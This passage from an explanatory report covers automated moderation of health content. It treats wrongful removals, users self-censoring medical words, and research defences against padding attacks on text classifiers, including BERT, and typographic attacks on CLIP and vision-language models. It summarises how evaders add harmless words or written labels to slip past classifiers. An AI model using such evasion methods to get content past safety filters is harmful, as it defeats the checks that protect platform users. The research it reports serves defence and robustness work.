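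EFF's evidence has the same limitation. For its Stop Censoring Abortion project, EFF asked people to send in their story if they or someone they knew had lost an abortion-related post or been shadowbanned. It received nearly 100 submissions. Pinsof and York write that almost none of the posts and accounts they reviewed had broken the platform's stated rules. The submissions help show what kinds of mistakes occur, but EFF itself judged whether the rules had been broken, and nobody knows how many similar posts stayed up without trouble.

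The submissions show how much harm a mistake can do. Meta locked the accounts of Red River Women's Clinic and of RISE, a research centre at Emory University, after they posted about mifepristone. Both got their accounts back only after press attention or help from personal contacts. Women Help Women lost its account without a warning, although Meta's policy is to disable accounts only after repeated violations. Pinsof and York want clearer rules, consistent enforcement, better explanations, appeals that work without inside help, and more human review of health posts that automated systems flag.

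### Restrictions with other causes

Some complaints have little to do with rare training examples. The most widely reported one involved Bella Moon, an Irish company that sells pregnancy pillows. Its founder, Irene Breen, told the BBC that Instagram removed an advert in January 2025 and that Meta then said by phone that the problem was the word "pregnancy". Breen removed the word from the product's name and the company's web addresses, and getting the restriction lifted took ten months of talks, according to twig24's *임신이 성적 단어? 발칵…‘세그스’ 단어 쓰는 여성들, 이유 있었다* (2026).

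After the BBC's report, Meta said that people can use the word freely in posts. That is compatible with Breen's account, which was about adverts. The Independent reported that Meta had reclassified the pillow as a medical device in the same month that it introduced new health categories for advertisers, partly to keep sensitive health data out of its systems. Better training examples for a nudity classifier would therefore not have helped Bella Moon.

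Rules on political advertising have also blocked health campaigns. Index on Censorship's *Big tech suspends ads for sexual health groups in Australia* (2026) describes a campaign by the National Association of People with HIV Australia about new treatments that stop people passing on the virus. Facebook rejected the adverts under its policy on "social issues, elections or politics". The association suspects that hostile users had organised false complaints. If so, they misused the reporting system against honest posters, much as evaders misuse medical words to get past the classifier.

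Low reach is the hardest complaint to assess. Vicari, in *‘I get caught up in the numbers game’*, describes a bowel cancer survivor whose bikini pictures may get thousands of views while posts about living with a stoma, an opening in the abdomen that drains waste into a bag, reach far fewer people. A platform that ranks posts by how many people respond to them could produce this difference without finding that either kind of post breaks its rules. The person posting can't tell this apart from a shadowban.

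### A post that human reviewers also misjudged

In February 2026 a woman posted an Instagram video about the drugs doctors had given her during pregnancy and labour. Her caption described the side effects of several anti-sickness medicines and her experience of fentanyl, a powerful opioid that is also a common street drug, and said that only an epidural had brought her relief. Automated detection flagged the post, and after several human reviews Meta removed it for admitting to personal use of a "high-risk drug". Meta also gave her account a strike and temporarily restricted it. She appealed, but Meta upheld the removal after another human review.

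The Oversight Board announced on 28 July, in *Pregnancy Prescription Drugs Case To Examine Awareness-Raising Content*, that it would hear the case. Meta called the removal an error in *Prescription Drugs in Pregnancy and Childbirth* (2026), published the same day. Meta's rules allow people to say they have used prescription drugs if only adults can see the post and Instagram doesn't recommend it to other users. The company restored the video on those terms and reversed the strike.

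This case raises a problem for EFF's proposal to expand human review. People reviewed the video more than once and got it wrong each time, perhaps because the caption named a drug that the rules list as high-risk and they did not consider the hospital setting. More reviewers would help only if they knew the exception and had time to apply it.

Reviewers' mistakes can also spread to the classifier. If decisions like this one enter its training data, it is trained to flag a woman's description of her labour as a violation. An expert quoted by twig24 similarly said that wrongly classified posts accumulate and the same error recurs. Few of these labels get corrected, because the Board hears only a tiny share of appeals.

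Even after the correction, the video is less visible than an ordinary post. Pinsof and York accept that drugs such as fentanyl are difficult to moderate, because they are legal on prescription but also abused without one. However, they object to limiting recommendations of posts that educate people or share experiences of reproductive health. The Board asked for public comments on these limits and on how common wrongful enforcement is.

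### How avoiding medical words makes information harder to find

Many people who post about health change what they write to avoid triggering the classifiers. They write "seggs" for "sex", replace letters with asterisks or emoji, or avoid some subjects. In CensHERship's 2026 survey, 65% of respondents said they censored themselves for fear of shadowbans and similar measures, up from 53% a year earlier, as twig24 reported. The rise may be real, but the two surveys probably reached different people, and who chose to answer could explain some of it.

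Other health organisations also report censoring their own posts. The Center for Intimacy Justice, an American campaign group, surveyed 159 organisations, companies and individuals working on intimate health. According to heise online's *Digital censorship of intimate health*, many companies edited their posts to avoid automated blocks, which often made the posts less medically accurate or less clear. In Australia, the charity Queensland Positive People told Index on Censorship that it was starting to censor itself after a platform approved a set of posts one day and blocked them the next.

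Substitute words make posts harder to find. Someone who has just heard the words "vulval cancer" from a doctor will search for those words, and a post that uses a nickname for the vulva won't match unless the search engine connects the two terms. People reading in a second language may not understand the nickname. Sometimes the platform blocks the correct term. According to New Internationalist, the Eve Appeal, a British charity for gynaecological cancers, was posting a patient's story in July 2023 when it discovered that Instagram had banned the hashtag for vaginal cancer.

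Health posts that use plain wording can also be removed. The Eve Appeal, a charity, told the BBC that Instagram had removed a labelled drawing of the vulva that explained the signs of vulval cancer. Instagram rejected the charity's first appeal, then restored the post some weeks later behind a "sensitive content" screen. Meta did not comment on this case but said that it allows women's health content and is working with organisations in the field to improve its systems.

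It is also unclear whether the substitutes work. Mangaldas, a sexual health creator, told The Fuller Project that platforms had started flagging an emoji that creators once used safely, so she had invented her own vocabulary. Carolina Are, a creator and researcher at Northumbria University, doubted these strategies because outsiders know too little about how the algorithms work.

Respelling could make the classifiers worse. A classifier is less likely to apply the health exception to a post that avoids the name of a disease, and any data the platform later uses for training loses a permitted example of the word. Suppose the training data contains equal numbers of permitted and rule-breaking posts, and a medical word appears in 100 of the permitted posts and 50 of the rule-breaking ones. The word is then a sign that a post is permitted. If 60 of the honest posters switch to a nickname and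 the rule-breaking posts stay the same, the word appears in only 40 permitted posts and 50 rule-breaking ones, so it becomes a sign that a post breaks the rules.

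## How can text classifiers be made to resist added words?

Medical words become less reliable evidence that a post is harmless when evaders add them or honest posters avoid them. Developers can retrain a classifier as usage changes, or design it so that harmless words do little to lower its score. Some designs mathematically guarantee resistance to padding, either for a few added words or for any number. They achieve this by responding less to harmless words, but a context exception requires the classifier to respond to those words.

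### Training on padded examples

Adversarial training is the simplest defence, but it offers no guarantee. It worked well in most of the earlier spam and hate speech experiments, though these tested it only on padding from the same source as the training examples.

Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos (2020), in *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification*, tried a weaker kind of padding. They lengthened toxic comments by repeating harmless phrases already in them, so the added words were not especially typical of permitted text. The table shows the share of toxic texts flagged by BERT and by CDAE, a model the researchers had designed to cope with altered spellings.

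| Model and test texts | No added text | Repeated phrases | Repeated phrases, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Wikipedia comments | 0.914 | 0.882 | 0.904 |
| CDAE, Wikipedia comments | 0.894 | 0.810 | 0.882 |
| BERT, tweets | 0.721 | 0.650 | 0.650 |
| CDAE, tweets | 0.742 | 0.708 | 0.683 |

Adversarial training repaired most of the damage for Wikipedia comments but none of it for tweets. The models learned from about 159,000 comments but only 13,000 tweets, which may explain the difference. The tweet results are also less certain, because the test contained only 860 tweets and CDAE's last two figures differ by only a few tweets.

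The modest losses don't show that BERT resists padding in general, since other added text has made spam detectors built on it fail completely.

When Kurita and colleagues also altered the spelling of toxic words, BERT's recall on Wikipedia comments fell from 0.91 to 0.60. Adversarial training raised recall only to 0.77 and lowered the model's F1 score on unaltered comments by about 5%. Kurita and colleagues explained that adversarial training requires developers to know the attack in advance, including the attacker's word list, which attackers can easily change.

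The side effects can be much worse. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes two earlier attempts to train malware detectors on disguised examples. One raised the share of harmless files flagged to as much as 85%, and the other to 67%. A platform that trained its classifier this way would remove far more health posts than it does now.

### Judging a message by its worst part

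Multiple-instance learning divides a text into parts and scores each one separately, so harmless parts don't offset harmful ones. The text counts as rule-breaking if any part does. People label only whole texts, so the program has to learn which parts break the rules.

Suppose that a harmful passage scores 6, each harmless passage scores −2, and the platform acts on anything above 3.

| Harmless passages added | Sum of the scores | Highest score |
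|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | −2 | 6 |

Adding two harmless passages brings the sum below the threshold, but the highest score stays the same however many are added. Using the highest score works only if the padding stays out of the harmful part. If harmless words scoring −4 are in the same part as the harmful passage, that part scores 2 and the whole text gets through.

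Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, tested the approach on email. Instead of taking a strict maximum, they estimated a probability $p_j$ that each part was spam, and combined the parts with

$$P(\text{spam})=1-\prod_{j}(1-p_j)$$

which is the probability that at least one part is spam, if the parts are independent. If one part has a probability of 0.9 and four harmless parts have 0.05 each, the result is 0.92. Separate harmless parts therefore can't lower the total, and in fact raise it slightly.

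The researchers used 36,674 messages from a public collection, sorted by date into eleven sets. They trained each filter on one set and tested it on the next, after adding up to 500 harmless words to half of the spam. They set every filter so that 90% of the messages it flagged were spam. The table gives the share of spam that each filter caught.

| Filter | No words added | 500 words added to half the spam |
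|---|---|---|
| Multiple-instance, words grouped by type | 0.963 | 0.927 |
| Multiple-instance, message cut in half | 0.972 | 0.673 |
| Logistic regression | 0.986 | 0.567 |
| Support vector machine | 0.984 | 0.531 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.984 | 0.500 |

Naive Bayes did about as badly as a filter that caught all the unpadded spam and none of the padded spam. The best filter sorted each message's words into three groups: typical of spam, neutral, and typical of legitimate mail. The padding went into the last group and didn't affect the spam-like words. A filter that cut messages in half worked less well because a long enough block of padding extended into both halves. Spreading the padding through the message instead of putting it at the end reduced that filter's recall further, to 0.506.

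Jorgensen and colleagues also tried discarding the neutral and legitimate groups. Padding then had no effect, but the filter never caught more than 76% of the spam, evidently because the words it ignored were very useful for telling spam from legitimate mail.

None of these filters was guaranteed to resist added words. In an extreme test, the researchers gave the attacker full knowledge of the training data and added every harmless word that could help evade the filter to every spam message. The ordinary filters then caught less than 6% of the spam. The best multiple-instance filter caught 74%, but so many of the messages it flagged were legitimate that the researchers considered it defeated too.

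Retraining on padded spam helped most of the filters. Once the training spam contained 30 added words per message, the harmless words became signs of spam, so padding made a message more likely to be caught.

Judging a post by its worst part has two further drawbacks. A long post is more likely to contain a part that the classifier misjudges. If each harmless part has a 1% chance of scoring too high, a permitted post with 20 parts has an 18% chance of removal. Scoring the parts separately can also remove a statement from its context. A post that quotes an insult to condemn it looks hateful if the classifier scores the quotation alone.

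### Guarantees for a limited number of changes

A stronger kind of defence includes a proof that certain changes cannot alter the classification. Chen and colleagues trained such a classifier for malicious PDF files. It represents each file as a list of ones and zeros showing which components the file contains. Inserting material into the branch of the file that holds its pages can change up to 1,195 of these entries, which allows $2^{1195}$ combinations, too many to test individually.

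Instead, the researchers calculated a limit on the score that holds for all the combinations at once. For example, suppose the score is $3-0.5a-0.2b+0.4c$, and an attacker can set $a$, $b$ and $c$ to 0 or 1. The lowest possible score is 2.3. If the threshold is 2, this shows that no combination gets the file through, without trying all eight. A neural network requires a more complicated calculation of the same kind at each layer.

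Chen and colleagues trained a classifier on these worst cases. On average over three types of change, they could prove that it would still catch 92% of 3,416 malicious test files. It wrongly flagged 0.56% of harmless files, compared with less than 0.1% for the best ordinary PDF classifiers.

Covering a caption this way is harder, because an evader can choose from an unlimited vocabulary and put the words anywhere. Randomized deletion addresses this by making many copies of a text and deleting random words from each. An ordinary classifier labels every copy, and the most common label becomes the verdict. If the program deletes 90% of the words, most copies contain few or none of the evader's added words, so a little padding can't change many labels.

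For a classifier with two labels, a short calculation shows how much padding this can withstand. Let $q$ be the share of a post's copies that the classifier flags, and $p$ the probability of deleting each word. An evader adds $k$ words. A copy loses all of them with probability $p^k$, and such a copy is indistinguishable from a copy of the original post. At least $q\,p^k$ of the copies will therefore be flagged, and the post will still be caught as long as

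$$q\,p^k>\tfrac{1}{2}$$

If $p$ is 0.9 and $q$ is 0.95, this holds for up to six added words. Beyond that, the classifier may still catch the post, but this isn't guaranteed. Even if the classifier flagged every copy of the original, the limit would still be six words. It would be three if the program deleted 80% of the words and 13 if it deleted 95%.

The method began with RS-Del, a 2023 malware detector. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) adapted it to text and to classifiers with more than two labels. The guarantee covers any mixture of added, deleted and replaced words, up to a number that differs from text to text. The table compares the adapted method with an ordinary classifier based on the same language model, RoBERTa.

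| Task | Average length in words | Share of words deleted | Accuracy of ordinary classifier | Accuracy with CERT-ED | Median number of edits covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 38 | 80% | 94.8% | 93.3% | 2 |
| Film reviews | 231 | 90% | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 |
| Spam | 228 | 90% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 |
| Unreliable news (LUN) | 270 | 90% | 99.2% | 98.3% | 6 |
| Unreliable news (SatNews) | 385 | 95% | 94.2% | 92.1% | 8 |

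Accuracy fell most on film reviews. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because a single word such as "not" can reverse a review's meaning. Spam has many signs scattered through it, so a classifier can recognise it even when most of the words are missing.

The guarantee is statistical. The researchers used 1,000 copies to choose a label and another 4,000 to estimate, with 95% confidence, how many edits that label could withstand. Running a classifier a thousand times per post would be expensive for a company that handles as many posts as Meta. The guarantee also covers only whether the verdict stays the same, not whether it is right, so the method can certify the wrongful removal of a health post.

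A fixed deletion rate suits some texts better than others, because a long text can lose a larger share of its words and remain recognisable. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) makes the rate depend on length. For example, the program might delete 90% of a 200-word text and 95% of a 400-word text, keeping about 20 words of each. Robustness is harder to prove than with a fixed rate, because an evader who adds words also changes the rate.

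In tests on reviews, spam and unreliable news, *AdaptDel* covered over 50% more edits on average than earlier methods, while accuracy fell by at most 2%. The gains were largest for long texts. Short texts keep the ordinary deletion rate, so the method would do little for most captions.

A guarantee that covers six or eight added words falls far short of the 500 that Jorgensen and colleagues added, but it does cover the two words "breast cancer". If a picture in a health post is permitted only because of a short caption, the classifier has to change its verdict when that caption is added, so it can't also be guaranteed to keep the same verdict whenever a few words are added.

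### Classifiers whose score cannot fall

A monotone classifier protects against any amount of padding. Write $x\sqsubseteq y$ if someone can turn $x$ into $y$ by adding material without removing or altering anything. A classifier $f$ is monotone if

$$x\sqsubseteq y\;\Rightarrow\; f(x)\leq f(y)$$

so adding something can raise the score for rule-breaking or leave it unchanged, but never lower it. If a post scores above the threshold $t$, then every padded version of it does too, because $f(y)\geq f(x)>t$. This remains true even if the evader knows exactly how the classifier works.

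The simplest way to make a classifier resist added words is to use one that adds up word weights and forbid negative weights. Adding "breast cancer" to a post could then raise its score or leave it unchanged, so the phrase could never offset the rest of the post.

The classifier's features must also never decrease when someone adds text. In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) proved that a detector resists a given set of changes if those changes can only increase its features and its score can only rise with them. Many common features don't meet this condition. For example, adding harmless words lowers the proportion of harmful words in a text, though not their count. When Gimenez and colleagues combined a monotone classifier with standard features for Windows programs, some of which were proportions, attacks still got more than a quarter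 of the malicious programs past it.

None of the attacks worked against the monotone classifier when it used 40 features that the researchers had chosen to be hard to reduce. But it was much less accurate. It scored a random malicious program above a random harmless one 76% of the time, compared with 92% for an ordinary classifier of the same type using the same features.

A monotone classifier loses accuracy because it can't use evidence that something is harmless. Incer and colleagues built a monotone detector for Windows programs in 2018 and reported a drop of about 13% in its detection rate, according to *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026). Herzog and colleagues set out to reduce this loss with a detector called MalSets.

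MalSets examines Android apps. It receives a list of an app's features, such as the permissions it requests and the system functions it calls. A general text encoder turns the name of each feature into a list of numbers, and a small neural network turns that into 200 scores. For each of the 200 scores, MalSets keeps only the highest value that any feature produced. It then adds these up using weights that can't be negative:

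$$f(S)=b+\sum_{j=1}^{200} w_j\,\max_{s\in S}\phi_j(s),\qquad w_j\geq 0$$

Here $S$ is the set of features, $\phi_j(s)$ is the $j$th score of feature $s$, and $b$ is a constant. Adding a feature can only raise a maximum or leave it unchanged, so the total can't fall. The neural network that produces the individual scores needs no restrictions, so it can learn complicated patterns.

Both parts of the design are necessary. Taking the maximum preserves signs of malware, but if some final weights are negative, an attacker can still lower the total by raising the scores that count as signs of a harmless app. The table shows how several detectors performed on apps from Google Play. In the strongest attack, the attacker knew each detector's inner workings and could add up to 100 pieces of harmless code to a malicious app.

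| Detector | F1 score without attacks | Detected malware that the strongest attack got through |
|---|---|---|
| MalSets without the ban on negative weights | 0.481 | 96.5% |
| MalSets | 0.384 | 0% |
| Monotone decision trees | 0.239 | 0% |
| Monotone linear classifier | 0.236 | 0% |
| Monotone neural network | 0.131 | 0% |

MalSets did far better than the other monotone detectors, and better than most ordinary ones in the same tests. But banning negative weights still lowered its F1 score by a fifth.

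Most of the improvement over the other monotone detectors came from the way MalSets combines features. The others used a fixed list of 10,000 features, and a version of MalSets limited to the same list still scored 0.350. Using every feature raised this to 0.384. A fixed list misses many features because 85% of the feature names in the test period had never appeared in the training year. Missing features are especially harmful to a monotone detector, which can't flag a malicious app without also flagging every harmless app that seems to have the same features and more. Herzog and colleagues found that this affected 32% of malware with the fixed list and 3% when the detector could use every feature.

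Whether the guarantee is worth the loss in performance depends on how many people attack. In another test, attackers altered every malicious app, and both versions of MalSets learned from 400 newly labelled apps each month. The unrestricted version's F1 score fell to 0.367, slightly below the monotone version's 0.384. It fell to 0.303 when the attackers also made their apps look harmless enough to avoid being selected for labelling. The monotone version was 0.02 to 0.08 better when every attacker used padding, but 0.10 worse when none did. A platform where few evaders pad their posts would probably lose more than it gained from using the monotone version.

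All of these results come from malware detection, so they don't show how well a monotone classifier would work on social media posts. The guarantee also covers only additions. Misspelling a harmful word removes the original word from the post, so the score can fall.

### Why a context exception rules out a monotone classifier

Malware does the same damage whatever harmless code surrounds it. A picture of a breast is different, because the nudity rule may forbid the picture alone but permit it with a genuine explanation of cancer symptoms. Call the picture alone $x$ and the picture with its explanation $y$. A classifier that applies the rule correctly must satisfy

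$$f(x)>t\geq f(y)$$

But $y$ is $x$ with something added, so a monotone classifier must score $y$ at least as high as $x$. If it removes the picture alone, it must also remove the picture with its explanation. More training data or a larger network wouldn't help, because the contradiction follows from the definitions.

Herzog and colleagues describe the same limit for malware. A monotone detector could not separate malicious apps from harmless ones if the only difference were that the harmless apps contained extra signs of harmlessness. This problem is rare for a malware detector that can read every feature, but a context exception deliberately creates it for every post it covers.

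Letting added words lower a post's score, but never turn a removed post into a permitted one, doesn't solve the problem. The exception requires a removed post to become permitted when someone adds a genuine explanation. Gimenez and colleagues also proved that any detector with this weaker property is equivalent to a monotone classifier applied to suitably transformed features, so a cleverer design can't avoid the conflict.

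Their definition suggests a way around it, because a detector needs to resist only the changes that an attacker is able to make. A platform can safely let a piece of evidence lower the score if evaders can't add that evidence to their posts. Typed words such as "breast cancer" don't qualify, since evaders can easily add them.

Experiments on malware suggest that using hard-to-change features can help more than a monotone design. Gimenez and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier, a random forest, on 40 such features, and it resisted attacks on 98.5% of the malicious programs. It also had a 95% chance of ranking a malicious program above a harmless one, far better than either of their monotone classifiers with the same features. A random forest trained on a standard set of several thousand features was slightly more accurate but resisted only 81% of the attacks.

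Those 40 features were hard to change because the researchers assumed the attacker didn't have the malware's source code, but someone who posts a picture can usually edit both the picture and the caption. For a health post, the hard-to-fake evidence would have to be something an evader can't reproduce without spoiling the post for its audience, such as a close-up with a label on each symptom. Otherwise it would have to come from outside the post, such as from the publishing account's record. Relying on account records would help established charities more than a private person who shares a symptom guide once a year.

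Even then, a classifier given only the post can't distinguish a genuine one from an identical fake, such as a clip taken from a real medical documentary.

### A violation detector followed by a context check

The conflict suggests dividing the work between two programs. A monotone detector $V$ would look only for signs of a violation. A separate check $C$ would examine the posts that $V$ flags and return 1 if it finds genuine health context and 0 if it doesn't. The platform would remove a post when

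$$V(x)>t\quad\text{and}\quad C(x)=0$$

Adding a real explanation can save a post, so the system as a whole isn't monotone. But by the rule above, padding can't save a post that the system would otherwise remove, as long as nothing an evader can add will lower $V$ or change $C$ from 0 to 1. All the difficulty is therefore in designing a $C$ that evaders can't change this way.

If $C$ only searches for "breast cancer", the design amounts to a keyword exemption. If $C$ adds up the weights of medical words, an evader can pad the post with medical words. The design still improves on a single classifier that weighs everything together, because everyday harmless words no longer help and an evader has to imitate a health post. Developers could train $C$ on matched pairs of genuine and fake health posts. $C$ could also be slower and more thorough than $V$, since it would process only flagged posts.

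The earlier invented example shows how accurate $C$ would have to be. Each month, the platform's classifier wrongly removes 2,000 posts about breast cancer and correctly catches 950,000 that break the nudity rule. Suppose $V$ performs equally well, and $C$ recognises 80% of the genuine posts, which saves 1,600 of them. Suppose also that $C$ wrongly approves 5% of the rule-breaking posts that carry the phrase and none of the others. The number of extra rule-breaking posts equals the number of genuine posts saved when

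$$950{,}000\times s\times 0.05=1{,}600$$

where $s$ is the share of rule-breaking posts that carry the phrase. This gives about 3.4%, sixteen times the limit of 0.21% for a full exemption. If evaders learned to fool $C$ half the time, the limit would fall to 0.34%, not much better than the exemption.

Mistakes about ordinary rule-breaking posts matter even more, because these posts are so numerous. If $C$ wrongly approved just 0.5% of the 950,000, it would let through 4,750 posts to save 1,600. To break even, it would have to approve fewer than 0.17%. $C$ could do this by rejecting any post that doesn't mention a medical subject. The phrase "breast cancer" would then be necessary for approval but not sufficient. As with a full exemption, a genuine picture with no words that the program can read would not benefit.

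The calculation also assumes that $V$ would catch just as many rule-breaking posts after being made monotone. If the 13% loss in Incer and colleagues' malware tests applied here, $V$ would miss about 120,000 more of these posts a month. The change would then increase the number caught only if padding would otherwise hide more than 13% of the posts that the classifier could catch. The actual loss might be smaller, because $C$ would use some of the evidence of harmlessness that $V$ ignores.

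For pictures, a simpler way to protect $V$ from captions is to give it only the image. A detector that takes only the image as input gives the same score whatever caption the user types, without a ban on negative weights. This separation is not possible for hate speech, because the insult and the words that condemn it are part of the same text. An image-only detector is also still vulnerable to text overlay, which is part of the image.

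## How do classifiers handle words and graphics placed over an image?

An image-only detector is still vulnerable to text overlays, emoji, stickers and borders. A platform can't simply ignore overlays, because they may contain the only explanation of a picture, as they did in the Brazilian breast cancer post.

Moderation software may fail to read words placed over an image, or it may read them and give them too much weight. An overlay can also hide part of the picture or prevent the platform from recognising a copy of an image it has already banned.

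### From pixels to a decision

Software traditionally moderates a picture with words on it in five steps. It finds the areas that contain text, turns them into characters, classifies the words, classifies the picture, and combines the two results. The first two steps are called optical character recognition, or OCR.

*Rosetta* (Borisyuk, Gordo and Sivakumar, 2018) describes the OCR system Facebook built to process hundreds of millions of images a day. One neural network drew a rectangle around each area likely to contain a word. A second network moved along each rectangle and predicted the most likely character at every position. For the word "LEARNING", it might produce "L-EE-A-RR-N-I-NN-G", where a hyphen means it found no character. The software then merged the repeated letters and deleted the hyphens.

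Because Rosetta read one character at a time, it could transcribe words not in any dictionary, such as web addresses. It stored the text and its position in a database for other programs to use. Borisyuk and colleagues mention search and recommendations as uses, and a moderation system can use the same output. The moderation system passes the text to a text classifier and the picture to an image classifier, then combines their scores, for example by averaging them.

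Video platforms have since replaced much of this arrangement with vision-language models, which take pictures and text together and answer in text. Running a large one on every upload is expensive. *Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at TikTok in which a small model selects videos for a large one to examine. The system increased the volume of automatically moderated content by 41%, at 1.5% of the cost of running the large model on everything.

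ByteDance, the company that created TikTok, has replaced more than 1,000 models, each trained for one policy, with a single vision-language model. This model writes a description of each video, which other parts of the system use to decide whether the video breaks a rule (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, *UNIVID*, 2026). In a simulation, the share of violations the system missed, weighted by views, fell from 0.255% to 0.146%. The "overkill rate", a measure of excessive enforcement, fell from 35.4% to 22.3%.

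A written description of a video can omit the detail that breaks the rules. In ByteDance's own test, UNIVID's descriptions included only 54% of the events that broke the rules. GPT-4.1's included 36%, partly because it refused to describe some of the videos.

ByteDance's system still receives the text that OCR extracts, alongside the video's description and title. Yu (2026), in *Complementing Text Based Moderation with Multimodal Grounding*, argues for keeping OCR because it reliably reads small words that appear only briefly. Yu started from a working system for detecting videos that lure viewers into financial fraud. That system transcribed the words on screen and gave the transcript to a language model, so it could not detect a QR code that appeared briefly without any text, or a gesture towards a button.

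In Yu's test, about half of the 984 events fell into this blind spot because their transcripts contained no telltale words. Yu identified these events by the absence of keywords such as "follow", so some may have included other relevant text. Adding a vision-language model while keeping OCR let the system detect events without text and raised the average overlap between predicted and actual time spans from 14% to 27%.

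### Four posts that need both the words and the picture

Suppose a platform permits a nude clinical photograph only if the post explains its medical purpose. It receives four posts. Two contain the same clinical photograph of a breast, one with a text overlay about the signs of cancer and one without. The third has the same overlay on a sexual photograph, and the fourth has it on a landscape. The platform should remove the sexual photograph and the clinical photograph without the overlay, and leave the other two posts up.

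A classifier that ignores the words on a photograph must treat the two clinical posts alike, so it gets one of them wrong. One that reads only the words must treat the three posts with the overlay alike, so it either leaves the sexual photograph up or removes the symptom guide and the landscape along with it.

Adding an image score to a text score can get all four right, but only under favourable conditions. Suppose the platform removes anything that totals more than 3. The clinical photograph scores 5, the landscape scores 0, and the health text subtracts 3. The table shows the totals for two possible scores of the sexual photograph.

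| Post | Correct decision | Total if the sexual photograph scores 9 | Total if it scores 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical photograph, health text | stays up | 2 | 2 |
| Clinical photograph, no text | removed | 5 | 5 |
| Sexual photograph, health text | removed | 6 | 2 |
| Landscape, health text | stays up | −3 | −3 |

If the sexual photograph also scores 5, the health text gets it through moderation. A detector that measures only how much nudity a picture shows could easily give it the same score as the clinical one. The symptom guide and the disguised sexual picture would then both score 5 for the image and −3 for the text, so no formula for combining the scores could separate them. Each classifier reduces its input to one number, which discards the information needed to distinguish the two.

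A model that processes the image and text together can check whether words match the part of the image they label. For example, it can lower the score only if the word "dimpling" is next to a patch of dimpled skin. But like a text classifier, it may learn to lower the score for the words "breast cancer" whatever the image shows, if those words appear mostly in permitted training examples.

### Testing whether a model compares words with pictures

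*The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) describes a dataset that Facebook's researchers built so that a classifier should fail if it judges only the words or only the picture. The paper illustrates the idea with the sentence "love the way you smell today" and a picture of a skunk. Each is harmless alone, but together they make an insult. The meme becomes harmless again if the skunk is replaced with roses, or if the words are changed to "skunks have a very particular smell".

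The dataset contains 10,000 memes. Where possible, annotators paired a hateful meme with harmless versions that changed only the picture or only the words. Each harmless version shares either its words or its picture with the hateful meme, so a model that looks only at the shared part can't tell the two apart. *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (2025), which tested a newer model on hateful memes, gives the word "blast" as an example. Over a picture of a man in traditional dress, it evokes an explosion and a racist stereotype, but over a picture of friends dancing, it means a good time.

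Averaging separate scores for the picture and the caption can't handle some combinations of this kind. Kiela and colleagues' other example puts "look how many people love you" on a picture of a tumbleweed. Suppose that both memes are hateful, but become harmless if they swap captions. To classify all four versions correctly, a method must give the hateful pair a higher total score than the harmless pair. But both pairs contain the same two pictures and the same two captions, so adding or averaging separate scores gives them equal totals.

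Half of the test memes were hateful, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. The table shows the results from 2020.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Picture only | 52.7% |
| Words only | 62.8% |
| Average of a picture score and a word score | 63.2% |
| Best model that processed both together | 69.5% |
| People with a few hours' training | 84.7% |

Averaging separate scores for the words and the image was hardly better than using the words alone. Models that processed both together did better, but even the best closed less than a third of the gap between averaging and human judgement.

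The public competition that followed attracted 3,173 participants. *Detecting Hate Speech in Memes Using Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches* (2020), which describes the third-placed entry, reports an accuracy of 76.5%. This figure isn't directly comparable with those in the table, because the organisers used a new test set. According to *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* (2020), the new set included harmless memes chosen because one of the earlier joint models had misclassified them.

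The pairs did not remove every shortcut. *Detecting Hate Speech in Multi-modal Memes* (2020) found that annotators had made most of the hateful memes harmless by replacing the words with a description of the picture. A model could therefore learn to treat plain descriptions as usually harmless without comparing them with the picture. Pairs of genuine and fake health posts could have a similar flaw if, say, all the genuine ones used formal medical language.

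### When the software does not read the words

OCR can fail because of an unusual font, a busy background, a blurred upload or a language the system handles poorly. Errors also accumulate across the two networks. If the first finds 95% of words and the second correctly transcribes 95% of those, the system reads about 90% of all words. If the errors are independent, it reads both words of "breast cancer" about 81% of the time. In practice, the two words usually share a font and background, so the system is more likely to read both or miss both.

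A classifier that fails to read the words over an image may miss an insult (a false negative) or remove a medical picture that the words explain (a false positive). The Oversight Board attributed the Brazilian removal to the second kind of error. A platform that measured its OCR only by how much more hate speech it caught would overlook such removals, so it would also need to test the system on health posts in every language its users write in.

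Better OCR reduces both errors, but it also makes it more important how much weight the classifier gives the words. An image classifier that can read text may give too much weight to a false medical label, which would have no effect on a classifier that can't read it.

### When the words outweigh the picture

The clearest evidence that a model can rely too heavily on overlaid words comes from CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP learned to match pictures with captions from the internet, and in doing so learned to read some of the words in pictures. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) examined what CLIP's individual units responded to. One unit responded to pictures of spiders, to the comic-book character Spider-Man, and to the written word "spider". Another responded to piggy banks and dollar signs.

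Written words can therefore activate the same units as the things they name. CLIP's top answer for a photograph of a chihuahua was "chihuahua", with a probability of 17.5%. After researchers wrote "pizza" on the photograph in eight places, CLIP gave "pizza" 83.7% and "chihuahua" 1.5%. They called this a typographic attack. They tried several words on 1,000 photographs, and the most successful changed the model's answer up to 97% of the time while altering only about 7% of the pixels. OpenAI's *multimodal neurons*, a shorter account of the work, reports that handwritten labels often worked too, so the attack needed "no more technology than pen and paper".

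CLIP seemed unable to understand words in non-Latin scripts, although it could recognise the scripts. An Arabic label, whether a false one or a genuine health label, would therefore probably have had little effect on how it classified an image.

The weakness matters beyond CLIP because many vision-language models use CLIP or a close relative to process images. *SCAM* (2025) tested such models on 1,162 photographs of objects next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. Misleading words reduced the accuracy of 99 models by an average of 26%, according to *Not What You Asked For* (2026). Models with larger language components were less susceptible to misleading words and better at understanding the text.

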